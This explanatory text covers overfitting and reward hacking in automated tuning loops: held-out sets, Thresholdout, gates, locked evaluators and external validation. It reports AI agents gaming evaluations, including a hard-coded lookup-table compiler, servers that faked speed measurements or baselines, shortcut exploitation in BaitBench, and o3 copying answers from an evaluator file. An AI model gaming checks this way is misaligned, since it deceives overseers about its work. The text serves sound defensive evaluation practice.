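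Comparing two versions takes fewer cases if both run on the same ones. For a five-point gain to equal two standard errors, the engineers need about 160 cases if the versions agree on 90% of them, and about 670 if the versions fail independently.

If the engineers split the pump's 1,000 hours in half, each half has about 25 faults, so a recall of 80% has a standard error of 8 points. Adding fault-free hours doesn't reduce that error. But a search over a single threshold can't overfit much, so the engineers can hold out half the faults or more. An agent that rewrites code needs a larger suite to tune on, and a larger held-out set too if it will be checked against that set repeatedly.

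### How often to look and how much to reveal

The safest policy is to score one version on the held-out set, once, after the search has ended. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, notes that a held-out score stops being a fair test as soon as a team changes its model in response to it. An engineer, like a program, is tuning on the held-out set if they see a disappointing result, adjust the loop and run it again.

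If the loop needs a check during the search, the engineers can keep a third set for that purpose. One method tested in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) uses a validation set to accept or reject changes to an agent, while the researchers measure progress on separate held-out tasks. They also switch off the agent's learning during those tasks, because tasks it remembers would no longer be new to it.

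When repeated looks are unavoidable, the damage depends on how much each one reveals. Gallego gives a bound that holds for any search strategy. For pass-or-fail cases, there is a 95% probability that the true pass rate is no more than r below the measured one, where

r = √(((k + 1) ln 2 + ln 20)/(2n))

and k is the number of bits revealed. A yes-or-no answer is one bit. To keep r at 10 points, ten yes-or-no answers take about 530 cases. Ten exact pass rates take about 4,400, because each could be any of n + 1 numbers. A single check of a version fixed in advance takes only 150. These are worst-case figures, and most searches will do less damage.

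A tuning loop may perform little worse if its only feedback is yes or no. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had AI agents develop machine-learning models on eight datasets, including images, text and census records. In one condition the agents saw every validation score, and in the other they learned only whether a model had beaten the best so far. On separate held-out data, the agents with yes-or-no feedback did as well or slightly better for all eight datasets.

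The researchers also calculated how far such a score can be off. With 5,000 validation cases and at most 50 submissions, the margin is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh record-breaker. The margin grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of possible answer sequences. There are only about 14 million ways to place seven records among 50 submissions, since the first submission always counts as a record. On the five classification tasks, validation and held-out scores differed by at most 1.9 points. All the agents used a Claude Opus model, so other agents may make more use of detailed scores.

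A yes-or-no policy works only if the loop receives no other information about the held-out set. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026) describes held-out tests for web applications whose failure messages could contain the exact text the program was supposed to display, so an agent that read them could copy the answer. The loop shouldn't see error messages or a list of the cases that failed.

### Thresholdout

Thresholdout, the filter that prevented overfitting in the coin-flip experiment by Dwork and colleagues, is a more elaborate way to limit what a held-out set reveals. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, give the full procedure. In a tuning loop, the suite would take the place of their training data:

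1. The engineers choose a tolerance T, a noise level τ and a budget B.
2. The loop asks a question whose answer is an average, such as "what share of cases does this version pass?"
3. The filter computes the answer on the suite and on the held-out set, and compares the difference with T plus some random noise.
4. If the difference is smaller, the filter returns the suite's answer. The loop learns only that the two roughly agree.
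5. If the difference is larger, the filter returns the held-out answer with noise added, and subtracts one from B.
6. When B runs out, the filter stops answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics without revealing much about any one person. Here the noise hides any single case's influence on the answers, so the loop can't fit its versions to individual cases.

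The budget limits only the number of questions on which the suite and the held-out set disagree. The number of other questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set. Dwork and colleagues derive two safe budgets for n held-out cases, and the engineers may use the larger:

B = τ²n

B = Cτ⁴n²/ln(1/(τβ))

In the second formula, β is the accepted probability of failure and C is a constant of at least 1/1400. Because n is squared, doubling the number of cases allows about four times as many corrections.

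For the coin-flip experiment, the researchers set T to 4 points and τ to 1 point. The classifier no longer overfitted the held-out set, but the accuracy the filter reported could still be up to 4 points off, because the filter returns the training accuracy whenever it is that close to the held-out accuracy. In a second experiment, 20 of the 10,000 attributes carried a weak but real signal, and the analyst still found a good classifier, so the filter hadn't blocked everything. Cross-validation, which rotates the cases used for testing, would not have solved the problem, because the analyst would still have chosen the attributes and checked the classifier on the same data.

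These settings were looser than the proof requires. Suppose the engineers set T to 5 points and want ten corrections, each with a 95% probability of being within 10 points of the truth. By the paper's formulas, they would need about 2.5 million held-out cases. With a few hundred cases, Thresholdout is at best a rule of thumb, and checking the held-out set only once is simpler and safer. The proof also assumes that both sets come from the same source. If the engineers split by time or by setting, results on the two sets may differ for reasons other than overfitting, and the filter will use up its budget on those differences.

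### BaitBench: shortcuts that disappear on hidden data

BaitBench, the benchmark by Prasad and colleagues, shows what happens when an agent runs the loop and the public test set is poorly split. Agents wrote programs to make predictions from tables of artificial data. One task had coin-flip labels, and two others had both a real signal and a shortcut.

In the first of these, the rows came in groups of five, like readings from the same device, with four in the training set and one in the public test set. About 40% of the variation in the target came from the features, another 40% from a fixed offset for each group, and the rest was noise. A model could legitimately learn only the part that came from the features, but an agent could also look up each group's offset in the training data. The hidden set contained new groups, whose offsets weren't in the training data. In the other task, each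 public test row had four near-copies in the training set with exactly the same target. Copying that target gave a nearly perfect score on the public test set, but the hidden set had no such near-copies to use.

Seven agents did 180 runs each, with ten repeats of every combination of three tasks, three dataset sizes and two prompts. Two AI judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then examined each run's record, submitted program and scores on both sets. They were told to call a run reward hacking if the program contained an exploit, or if the run showed the gap between public and hidden scores that the shortcut would produce. The overall reward hacking rate was 57.1%, ranging from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5, which logged no experiments in more than half of its runs, to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6.

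The judges agreed with each other on 93.6% of runs, and a third judge from another model family gave a similar overall rate, 59.5%. The check against people is weaker. Each judge matched the human verdict in 19 of 25 runs, although the researchers had picked difficult runs for this check.

The rate was 82.5% for the task with groups and 72.5% for the one with near-copies, but only 16.3% for the coin-flip task. The coin-flip rate was lower partly because the judges were told not to count some rule-breaking as reward hacking. Agents on this task often read the public labels to compare candidate models, which the rules forbade, but this alone didn't count if the submitted program didn't embody the leak and scored near chance on the hidden set. The distinction was hard to make, and one judge put the rate at 11.7% and the other at 21.0%. The task also had no ready-made shortcut to copy into a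 program. On the largest datasets, the public test set had 20,000 rows, so trying many models could hardly raise the score above 50%. Without this task, the overall rate would be 77.5%.

Half the runs included a warning against shortcuts, which lowered the cheating rate by 6.2 points on average, mostly because GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24.4 points. Four of the other agents showed no significant change. The warning had more effect on what agents wrote about their work. Among agents that cheated both with and without the warning, the share that openly questioned the validity of their method rose from 9.7% to 26.5%, but they still submitted the result. Asking agents to label each experiment as valid or invalid didn't clearly help. A hidden set split by group catches the shortcut whether or not the agent follows instructions.

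### SpecBench: working parts that fail together

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) holds out new combinations of features. Each of its 30 programming tasks gives an agent a written specification and visible tests that each check one feature. The hidden tests combine those features. For a database, separate visible tests check whether the program can join tables, group rows and filter the groups, and a hidden test might require all three in one query. The specification already requires everything in the hidden tests, and a reference program passes both sets. The researchers measure the gap by subtracting the hidden pass rate from the visible one.

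Agents scored close to 100% on the visible tests with every model, so the differences appeared only on the hidden tests. The gap between visible and hidden scores grew with task length, measured in lines of code in the reference program. These programs range from about 1,500 lines for one that reads data files to 110,000 for the core of an operating system. The 90th-percentile gap grew by 27 points for every tenfold increase in length. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. However, length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the gap (R² = 0.21).

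Zhao and colleagues report that smaller models had larger gaps, but they ranked the models by MMLU score, not size, so their result relates the gap to ability. Even the strongest models had a gap.

The most extreme case came from a task to build a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. OpenAI's Codex agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a table of 2,900 lines. Its "compiler" looked up each test and printed the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the loop kept the table because its visible score was higher.

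Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces didn't work together. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from a joined table.

When the researchers added tests of combinations to the visible suite, the gap shrank from 35 points to 9 on a database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler. It barely changed on several other tasks, probably because the agents couldn't make the features work together even when the tests required it.

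### When a gap isn't gaming

A positive gap can come from honest mistakes as well as from reward hacking. The hidden tests require combining features, which is harder than implementing them one at a time, so an honest but imperfect programmer will also fail more of them. Zhao and colleagues go too far when they treat any positive gap as reward hacking on the grounds that a program that follows the specification would pass both sets.

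SpecBench's case study shows this with a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision and developed against a different test suite. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points, although nobody had tuned it on the visible tests. Nearly all the extra failures were invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, and the suite used to develop it contained only valid programs. Agents tuned on the visible tests had a median gap of 55 points on this task, so difficulty alone is unlikely to explain most of their gap.

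Engineers can make the same comparison with a system that nobody tuned on either set, usually the loop's starting version. Suppose the tuned version scores 90% on the suite and 78% on the held-out set, while the starting version scores 70% and 61%. The starting version dropped nine points without any tuning, so the held-out cases are probably harder. The loop still gained 17 points on the held-out set, compared with 20 on the suite. If the starting version had scored 70% on both sets, the held-out gain would have been only 8 points, and overfitting or gaming would be a more likely explanation for the tuned version's drop.

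A small gap between the suite score and the held-out score may be due to chance. With a pass rate of 70%, 1,000 cases in the suite and 400 held out, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 2.7 points, so a gap of less than about five points may be noise.

A change in the base rate can also produce a gap. At a threshold of 0.70, the pump alarm catches 80% of faults and sounds in 3.2% of fault-free hours, which gives an F1 of 0.67 when 5% of hours have a fault. If only 2% of the held-out hours have a fault, F1 falls to 0.48 even though those two rates stay the same. The engineers can recognise this by comparing recall and the false-alarm rate separately, because neither depends on the base rate.

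Sometimes the held-out cases leave no room for improvement. One of Gallego's programs ran 1.40 times as fast as the starting program on the measured settings but only 1.01 times as fast on the held-out one, where the speed of the chip's memory already limited both programs. Gallego therefore examined the code behind all 16 failures. Nine were tuned to the measured settings at the expense of others, two gave wrong answers on settings the loop had never run, three used a method that suited only the measured data, and two had no room to improve. The headline failure rate of 30% includes all 16.

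Bertran and colleagues offer another test for overfitting. They gave a fresh agent the training data and a short description of the winning method, but not the validation data. If the method's gain depends on particular validation cases, it should disappear when the fresh agent rebuilds the method. To provoke overfitting, the researchers gave agents direct access to the validation cases and told them to maximise the score by any means. Of 102 versions, 38 scored more than 10% better on the validation set than on held-out data. Fresh agents could not reproduce any of these 38 from a description of 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. The test also wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64 as overfitted.

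### What a held-out set cannot detect

If the goal could be measured on the same scale as the score, the error in a suite's score would have two parts:

suite score − goal = (suite score − long-run score) + (long-run score − goal)

The long-run score is the average score over all the cases the system might meet. A held-out set with the same kind of cases, the same formula and the same evaluator estimates this average. It can therefore reveal the first part of the error, which includes overfitting, but not the second part, which comes from a misspecified score. Adding more cases doesn't change that.

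A threshold that flags every document keeps its 100% recall on new data, and its F1 can be just as misleading if positive cases are common. If 90% of the documents in a suite need review, this threshold has an F1 of about 0.95 on both the suite and a random held-out set. A classifier that distinguishes between documents would usually score a little lower on new cases, because its threshold is slightly overfitted to the old ones. Flagging everything avoids that drop, so it can look more stable than a classifier that works.

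The evaluator's mistakes carry over too, whether they are faults that the maintenance crew missed or an AI judge's preference for stock phrases.

This matters especially when tuning a single threshold, because the result will usually hold up on new data whether or not the alarm is useful. The held-out set then mainly tests for overfitting, which is less likely than a threshold that scores well but produces a useless alarm.

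BaitBench and SpecBench can expose more than ordinary overfitting because their hidden cases deliberately differ from the public ones. If BaitBench's hidden rows had come from the same groups as its public rows, looking up the offsets would have worked on both. Engineers can do the same for any shortcut they suspect. If the pump alarm might be reacting to passing lorries, they can hold out hours with heavy traffic and no fault. But they can do this only for shortcuts they have thought of, and Zhao and colleagues warn that even a small gap on their hidden tests doesn't prove a program correct.

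The traffic hours would also be useless if the score were recall, because false alarms don't affect recall. To catch an alarm that always sounds, the engineers have to measure something else on the held-out hours, such as the number of false alarms or the bill.

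## Limiting what the loop can change and see

A held-out set reveals a problem only after the loop has produced a result. Engineers can prevent some problems by limiting which values the loop may try, which files it can read or edit, and which changes it may keep. These limits take time, can rule out good versions along with bad ones, and do not prevent every problem.

### Ranges, edges and neighbours

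Most automated searches need a person to set the range of values, and Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance* warns that this choice can matter a good deal. For the pump, the engineers can base the lower limit on how many alarms the crew can answer. Over the 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, a threshold of 0.50 produces 158 alarms, about 27 a week, and a threshold of 0.60 produces 106, about 18 a week. If the crew can answer 20 a week, 0.50 is too low and 0.60 is acceptable. If a reading above 0.85 usually means that the pump is already damaged, the upper limit can be 0.85. Letting the loop search only from 0.60 to 0.85 excludes thresholds at which the alarm always sounds or never sounds.

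Limiting the range doesn't fix the score. A loop that maximises recall will now choose 0.60, the lowest value allowed, and if the engineers extend the range to 0.50, it will choose 0.50. When the chosen value moves with the limit like this, the score has no best value inside the range. *model selection.boundary*, from the German university TH Köln, describes a tool that flags such results automatically, by default marking any value in the outer 10% of its range.

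Some edge values are harmless. A loop that minimises the pump's bill would also choose 0.60, because the bill is $5,000 lower still at 0.50. The limit is there because the crew's time is limited, and the engineers can use the $5,000 as a rough estimate of what more crew time would be worth. A value can also look close to the edge only because of the scale. If the alarm used calibrated probabilities, the right threshold would be about 2%, which is near the bottom of a range from 0.1% to 100% on a linear scale but 43% of the way up on a logarithmic one.

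When a loop picks a threshold at the edge of its allowed range, engineers usually widen the range. They should first check the quantities the score leaves out. Otherwise, a loop tuned for recall will go straight back to a threshold at which the alarm always sounds.

Comparing the winning threshold with its neighbours also helps. The overfitted threshold of 0.7132 had an F1 of 0.684, compared with 0.667 at 0.70. If the next reading above 0.7132 comes from an hour with a fault, a threshold just above that reading has an F1 of 0.672. The peak therefore depends on three false alarms and one fault, and a sensor that drifts by 0.02 between services would erase it. The engineers can average the score over a band around each threshold, as wide as the expected drift, and choose the threshold with the best average. For a prompt, they can score a few rewordings of it.

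This check guards against overfitting but not against a misspecified score. Any threshold below the lowest reading in a faulty hour has 100% recall, so a threshold that makes the alarm sound constantly scores the same as its neighbours. The edge check would flag that threshold.

### When breaking a limit pays

Suppose the engineers want high recall but no more than 50 false alarms in the 1,000 hours. They could use a *penalty*, which subtracts w points from the score for each false alarm, or a *gate*, which rejects any setting with more than 50 false alarms. The table shows the penalised score, with recall in percentage points, for four values of w. It includes a new setting, 0.65, which catches 42 faults and gives 45 false alarms.

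| Threshold | Recall | False alarms | w = 0.05 | w = 0.2 | w = 0.6 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always sounds) | 100 | 950 | 52.5 | −90 | −470 | −2,750 |
| 0.50 | 96 | 110 | 90.5 | 74 | 30 | −234 |
| 0.60 | 92 | 60 | 89 | 80 | 56 | −88 |
| 0.65 | 84 | 45 | 81.8 | 75 | 57 | −51 |
| 0.70 | 80 | 30 | 78.5 | 74 | 62 | −10 |
| 1 (never sounds) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loop selects | | | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1 |

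Accepting f more false alarms improves the loop's score whenever recall rises by more than w × f points, where w is the weight on each false alarm. Lowering the threshold from 0.60 to 0.50 adds 4 points of recall and 50 false alarms, so it improves the score at any weight below 0.08. A large weight favors raising the threshold instead, and at w = 3 the loop switches the alarm off.

The gate selects 0.65, the setting with the highest recall among those within the limit. No value of w selects it, because any weight low enough to justify moving from 0.70 to 0.65 (4 points of recall for 15 more false alarms) also justifies moving to 0.60 (8 more points for another 15).

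Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove that in a simple mathematical example, every fixed weight either leaves the requirement unmet or meets it by worsening the main objective more than necessary. They argue that neural network training can have the same problem. Finding a usable weight also takes a lot of computation. In one example they reproduce, it took seven full training runs to find a weight that set at least half of a network's parameters to zero, as required. Their most important objection for accepting a result is that weights make decisions harder to hold to account. Raising a limit from 50 false alarms to 110 is a visible decision, but lowering the weight w from 0.2 to 0.05 has the same effect and looks like routine tuning.

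A penalty can also apply only to the excess above the limit, a method that Ramirez and colleagues exempt from their criticism. The 0.60 setting exceeds the limit by 10 false alarms and has 8 points more recall than 0.65, so it still scores higher than 0.65 if the weight w is below 0.8. Above that, the penalty selects the same setting as the gate. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for users of the evolutionary coding system AlphaEvolve, warns that the system may ignore such penalties. It recommends a much larger weight and, if that fails, an instruction that solutions breaking the limit are invalid whatever they score. A loop that compares finished versions can reject those that break the limit in code.

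Penalties are still the better choice for real trade-offs, such as the $100 cost of a false alarm. If every early version fails a gate, the loop gets no information about which came closest, so the engineers may need to report each version's distance from the limit while still rejecting it. A gate also doesn't reward doing better than the limit, so the loop will give up any margin if that raises the score.

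### A server that passed with 122 correct answers

*InferenceBench* (2026) shows what a gate can miss. It gave AI agents two hours and one H100 graphics chip to make a language model answer requests as fast as possible, and scored them on speed relative to a simple unoptimised server. Because an agent could gain speed by damaging the model, the gate required the optimised server to get at least 95% as many answers right as the original on 500 multiple-choice questions.

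In one run, the original model had answered 128 questions correctly, so the gate required 121.6, and the agent's server got 122. The server also reported generating a token, a short piece of text, every 6.4 nanoseconds. The unoptimised server took about 41 milliseconds, more than six million times as long. Judging by the server's code and the agent's log, the agent had subverted the speed measurement, perhaps by returning cached or made-up text. The quality gate worked as designed, but it measured only accuracy, and the fault was in the speed measurement.

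A tighter gate would have rejected this server without addressing the exploit. In two other runs, the agents independently found a trick that need not reduce accuracy. Their score depended on the time until the first piece of text arrived, so their servers immediately sent a single space before processing the prompt. The measured delay fell below 3 milliseconds, and the answers that followed could still be genuine.

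The margin was also small compared with the noise. If two servers agree on 90% of the 500 questions, the difference in their scores has a standard error of about 7 correct answers. The gate allowed a drop of 6.4 correct answers, so a slightly worse server had a good chance of passing.

*InferenceBench* therefore had a separate integrity gate, in which an AI judge inspected each run's code, logs and results. The judge flagged 11 of 180 runs, including this one, and those runs got no credit for their speed. A manual check of 50 runs found one violation the judge had missed and no false flags. Simpler checks would have caught the most blatant case. Google Cloud suggests looking at how long an evaluation takes, since a program that finishes in microseconds probably returns a hard-coded answer. Engineers can also set a maximum plausible score and investigate anything above it.

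### Locking the evaluator

An agent that can edit files may be able to change the program that scores it. The remedy is to keep a read-only evaluator outside the agent's workspace and compute the official score there. Atinafu and Cohen measured the effects of this safeguard and of separately locking the test data. Their agents edited machine-learning code for judging credit risk, classifying images and detecting the sentiment of sentences.

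The researchers compared four regimes. In the first, agents could edit the evaluator and the training code could read the test data. The second scored every run with a clean copy of the evaluator, stored elsewhere. The third blocked the training code from reading the test data, and the fourth combined both protections. For each of two language models, a scripted attacker did 120 runs per regime and tried both kinds of cheating in every run. Ordinary agents, which the researchers had simply asked to improve the score, did another 240 runs per regime for each model.

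| Regime | Scripted tampering succeeds | Scripted leakage succeeds | Ordinary agents compromise the score | Extra time, ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 100% | 100% | 50% | – |
| Evaluator locked | 0% | 100% | 0% | about 25–31% |
| Test data locked | 100% | 0% | 50% | a few per cent |
| Both locked | 0% | 0% | 0% | about 25–31% |

Each lock stopped one kind of cheating and had no effect on the other. The ordinary agents never tried to read the test data, so the evaluator lock alone was enough for them. The extra time is the median increase over the open regime. In control runs where the agent changed nothing, both locks together added only about 2%. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the larger figure to repeated evaluations and additional checks when agents edit the code.

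The 50% rate is weak evidence about current agents. The models were TinyLlama and a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, both very small by 2026 standards. The study counted any edit to the evaluation program as attempted tampering, whatever the reason. It also used two agent designs, and a rate of exactly one half for both models could mean that one design always edited the evaluator and the other never did. The results for the scripted attacker are more useful because that attacker tests the locks themselves, but the file monitor covers only the main program and can miss files read through a separate process.

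*InferenceBench* also recomputed its scores outside the agent's environment. In one variation, the researchers replaced the prompt's list of permitted optimisations with a single sentence about access to the machine and the internet. The judge then flagged six of Claude Opus 4.7's twelve runs. In two of them, the agent had interfered with the evaluation set-up, for example by supplying a fabricated accuracy baseline close to zero. This interference didn't change the official scores. But in many of the flagged runs, the agent had instead broken the rules by serving another publisher's ready-made compressed model under the original model's name. A separate evaluator can't prevent that, because the substitute really is faster.

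Google Cloud also advises hiding the scoring code from the model. This makes exploits harder to find, but many are easy to guess. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) told three leading models to cheat on 1,860 tasks without showing them the scoring code. They found exploits in 409, or 22%. In Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, they found exploits in 47 of 89 tasks. These figures count the evaluators that a determined agent could exploit, and an ordinary agent would exploit fewer.

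A repair that makes the evaluator stricter may also make it reject honest work. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) proposes a loop of three AI agents. One looks for an exploit, another changes the evaluator to block it, and the third checks that an honest solution still passes. The search has to continue after each repair because a task can have several exploits. One of the 1,860 audited tasks was open to separate attacks through fake packages, fake processes and fake programs.

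### Deciding which changes to keep

Wahi built a set of safeguards in response to failures such as the leaked answers and the deleted tax rules. The system improves prompts, and it divides the work so that no AI component can both propose a change and apply it:

1. A critic reads the failing cases and diagnoses the cause, but may not suggest new wording.
2. An optimiser drafts a small change to the prompt. It has no tools and never sees the evaluator.
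3. Fixed rules in code check the draft. It may normally add one example and make two edits. It may not tell the agent to read files or run commands, and the new prompt must keep the required output format.
4. An AI judge, which Wahi calls the teacher, reviews whether the change is general or merely memorises cases.
5. A coordinating agent, the only component with tools, applies the change and reruns the suite. It reverses the change if the pass rate on the tuning cases falls.

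The teacher can reject a change that the fixed rules allow, but it can't approve one that they forbid. This order also uses few tokens. In a run on 100 cases, the critic, optimiser and teacher together used about 15,000 tokens, while running the suite used about 45 million.

The agents under test also work without tools, so they can't look for stored answers. But one prompt told the agent to read a reference file, and four cases timed out because the agent kept trying to. A new instruction not to use tools fixed only two of them until Wahi moved it above the instruction to read the file.

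Before tuning, the coordinating agent splits each suite into tuning and held-out cases, then freezes the split. The AI components that write and review changes never see the held-out cases. On the 100-case suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 tuning cases and 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. The held-out gain amounts to only two cases, though Wahi considers the result good evidence that the improvement was general. The other held-out sets had four to eight cases, and suites with fewer than 20 cases had none.

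Each suite can also contain a canary, a case that an agent can't pass without access to the answers. A score of 100% then triggers an investigation before anyone accepts the result. A canary takes little effort to write and can reveal a leak that nobody anticipated. But it detects only access to the answers, and an agent that has them could fail the canary on purpose. Engineers should keep canaries out of the cases that the optimiser tries to fix. Otherwise the optimiser could add a rule such as "flag every full stop" to the prompt to pass them.

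Over roughly 50 iterations on ten suites, the safeguards intervened 13 times:

| Reason | Interventions |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the change | 6 |
| The change told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The change added too many examples | 2 |
| A placeholder replaced the judge's rubric | 1 |
| An agent passed a canary case | 1 |

The total overstates what the additional safeguards achieved. The six reversals, including one after a drop from 88.9% to 33.3%, came from the rule that a new version must not score worse, which nearly every tuning loop has. The teacher had approved all six changes, which shows its limits. The two rejections for too many examples look like the result of inconsistent rules, because the optimiser's instructions allowed three examples while the fixed rules allowed one. That leaves five interventions against changes or results that a simple loop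 might have kept. Wahi ran no comparison without the safeguards, so nobody knows how much harm they prevented.

Wahi acknowledges that these safeguards leave gaps. The teacher is an AI judge like those that failed earlier, and it reads text written to win its approval. The optimiser has up to three attempts and retains the teacher's objections, so a change accepted on the third attempt may only be better at getting the teacher's approval. The fixed rules catch only what someone thought to list. Three kinds of failure have no mechanical fix, including a judge that treats a trivial flaw as more serious than a grave one and a judge that fails correct reasoning because its wording differs from the reference.

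The stock phrases that pleased one of Wahi's AI judges could get past most of these safeguards. Adding them takes one small edit, requires no tools and doesn't change the output format. The held-out cases wouldn't expose them either, so the teacher is the only safeguard that might stop them.

### Instructions and training

An alternative is to make the optimiser less inclined to cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues studied what affects this tendency in eight settings, most of which don't involve coding. In one, a sales-assistant model could reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. In another, a customer-service model was supposed to send every customer a rating link, and the researchers measured whether it withheld the link from angry customers more often than from friendly ones. Two coding settings included a test with a wrong expected answer, so a program could pass every test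 only by being wrong or by treating that test as a special case.

Reinforcement learning made gaming more common. In four comparisons between a model and a version trained further in reasoning, the gaming rate rose by 32% to 170% of its starting value. The average increase across the four pairs was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, because some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. More reasoning at the time of use had a weaker effect. All six models tested gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error.

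The researchers also tried two changes to the prompt. One gave the model an honest alternative to completing an impossible task, such as skipping it. This greatly reduced gaming by models from OpenAI and xAI, but gaming by the other models stayed the same or rose slightly. It worked best in a data-entry setting with a missing file, where the gaming rate fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, whose rate was 7%. The other change was an instruction not to use the specific exploit available in that setting. It lowered the rate for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. Gaming nearly disappeared in the sales setting but fell only slightly in the coding settings with the wrong test.

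The results from these prompts probably overstate what an engineer can achieve, because the researchers knew the exploit in advance. BaitBench's more general warning against shortcuts lowered cheating by only 6.2 points. The models in the study are also older than the ones Gray Swan tested in late 2026, so the study's rates are out of date.

### Removing opportunities or changing the optimiser

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on removing opportunities for reward hacking. It tested 13 models on multi-step tasks, such as searching logs and building data pipelines, that they could solve honestly but that also offered shortcuts. When the ordinary set-up was replaced with one that had stricter output checks, fewer readable files and verification of each step, the share of runs with an exploit fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. The success rate barely changed, from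 83.2% to 82.8%.

In one ordinary run, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log. It found a file meant only for the evaluator and copied the answers from it. After Thaman removed that folder from the workspace, the model solved the task legitimately. Some of the overall reduction in exploits was automatic, because reading such a file counted as an exploit and the stricter set-up had no such file. The detector also looked for known kinds of exploit, so it may have missed new ones. Still, the unchanged success rate suggests that these models could mostly solve the tasks without the shortcuts.

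Exploit rates also varied widely between models. In the ordinary set-up, they ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which started from the same base model as R1-Zero but had much less reinforcement learning, had a rate of 0.6%. When Thaman made the honest solution harder and left the shortcuts as they were, the average rate rose for all 13 models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero reached 22.3%, and the two Claude models rose to between 1% and 2%, a change too small to be conclusive for either alone.

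For most tuning loops, removing opportunities to cheat should come first. Restrictions on what the loop can change or see still work when engineers switch models, and engineers can test them with a scripted attack. Few engineers can retrain a model. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studies how to reduce cheating by intervening inside the model, but acknowledges that restricting an agent's access to the tests is generally simpler.

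Changing the optimiser as well can help protect against exploits that nobody has found. The audit of 1,860 tasks suggests that there are many, and Thaman expects diminishing returns from stricter set-ups as models find subtler exploits. An agent that doesn't look for exploits is safer in an imperfect environment. Engineers can choose a model with a low cheating rate on tasks as hard as their own, state which methods are allowed, and give it an acceptable way to report failure.

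A grid search has no disposition that engineers could change, and it can produce a useless alarm without forbidden access. If the score is recall, an alarm that always sounds can pass even with a locked evaluator, a frozen split and an unused canary. A sensible threshold range, a gate on false alarms or a large enough penalty for them would prevent this, but these depend on the engineers knowing what a useful alarm has to do.

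## Validation outside the loop

Range limits, gates and locked evaluators protect against problems that the engineers foresaw. To find problems they didn't foresee, engineers need *external validation*, which means checking the system against data, measurements or outcomes from outside the setting where they tuned it. A held-out set usually isn't external, because it shares the suite's data source, type of labels and evaluator.

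### Four kinds of external check

An external check changes something that the suite and the held-out set have in common. On the pump, the engineers could change any of four things:

| What changes | Example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Place or period | They test the alarm on another factory's recordings, or on next winter's | The threshold suits only one machine, sensor or season |
| Way of measuring | A technician opens the pump every week, whether or not the alarm has sounded | The crew's marks are wrong, and the alarm has learned the same mistakes |
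| Inspection | An experienced engineer reads the alarm's code and its log | The alarm relies on a shortcut, or lacks a function that no test case covers |
| Outcome | They compare repair bills for pumps with and without the alarm | The alarm is correct but too late, or the crew ignores it |

These checks don't all catch the same failures. If the score is recall, an alarm that always sounds will also score well on another factory's recordings, but its log will show the problem, and so will the crew's timesheets. An alarm whose threshold suits only one factory could easily pass an inspection, because nothing in its code is wrong. For software, the inspectors can be a project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. METR has compared their judgement with the results of automated tests.

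Only an outcome check measures the goal itself. It is usually the slowest check, and its result may not show why a system failed.

### A sepsis alert on a hospital's own patients

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and early treatment can save lives. The Epic Sepsis Model, part of Epic Systems' hospital records software, gives each patient a risk score and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chooses. In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and other researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at the university's hospital. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that the researchers excluded scores produced after a doctor had intervened.

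Their main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

At an alert threshold of 6, the stays fell out like this:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
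|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

Recall, which doctors call sensitivity, was 33%. Precision was 12%, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays, and flagging the same number of stays at random would have given a recall of 18% and a precision of 7%. The model was better than chance, but not by much. Doctors had also promptly treated most of the 843 sepsis patients it flagged, without its help. Only 183 had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 alerts.

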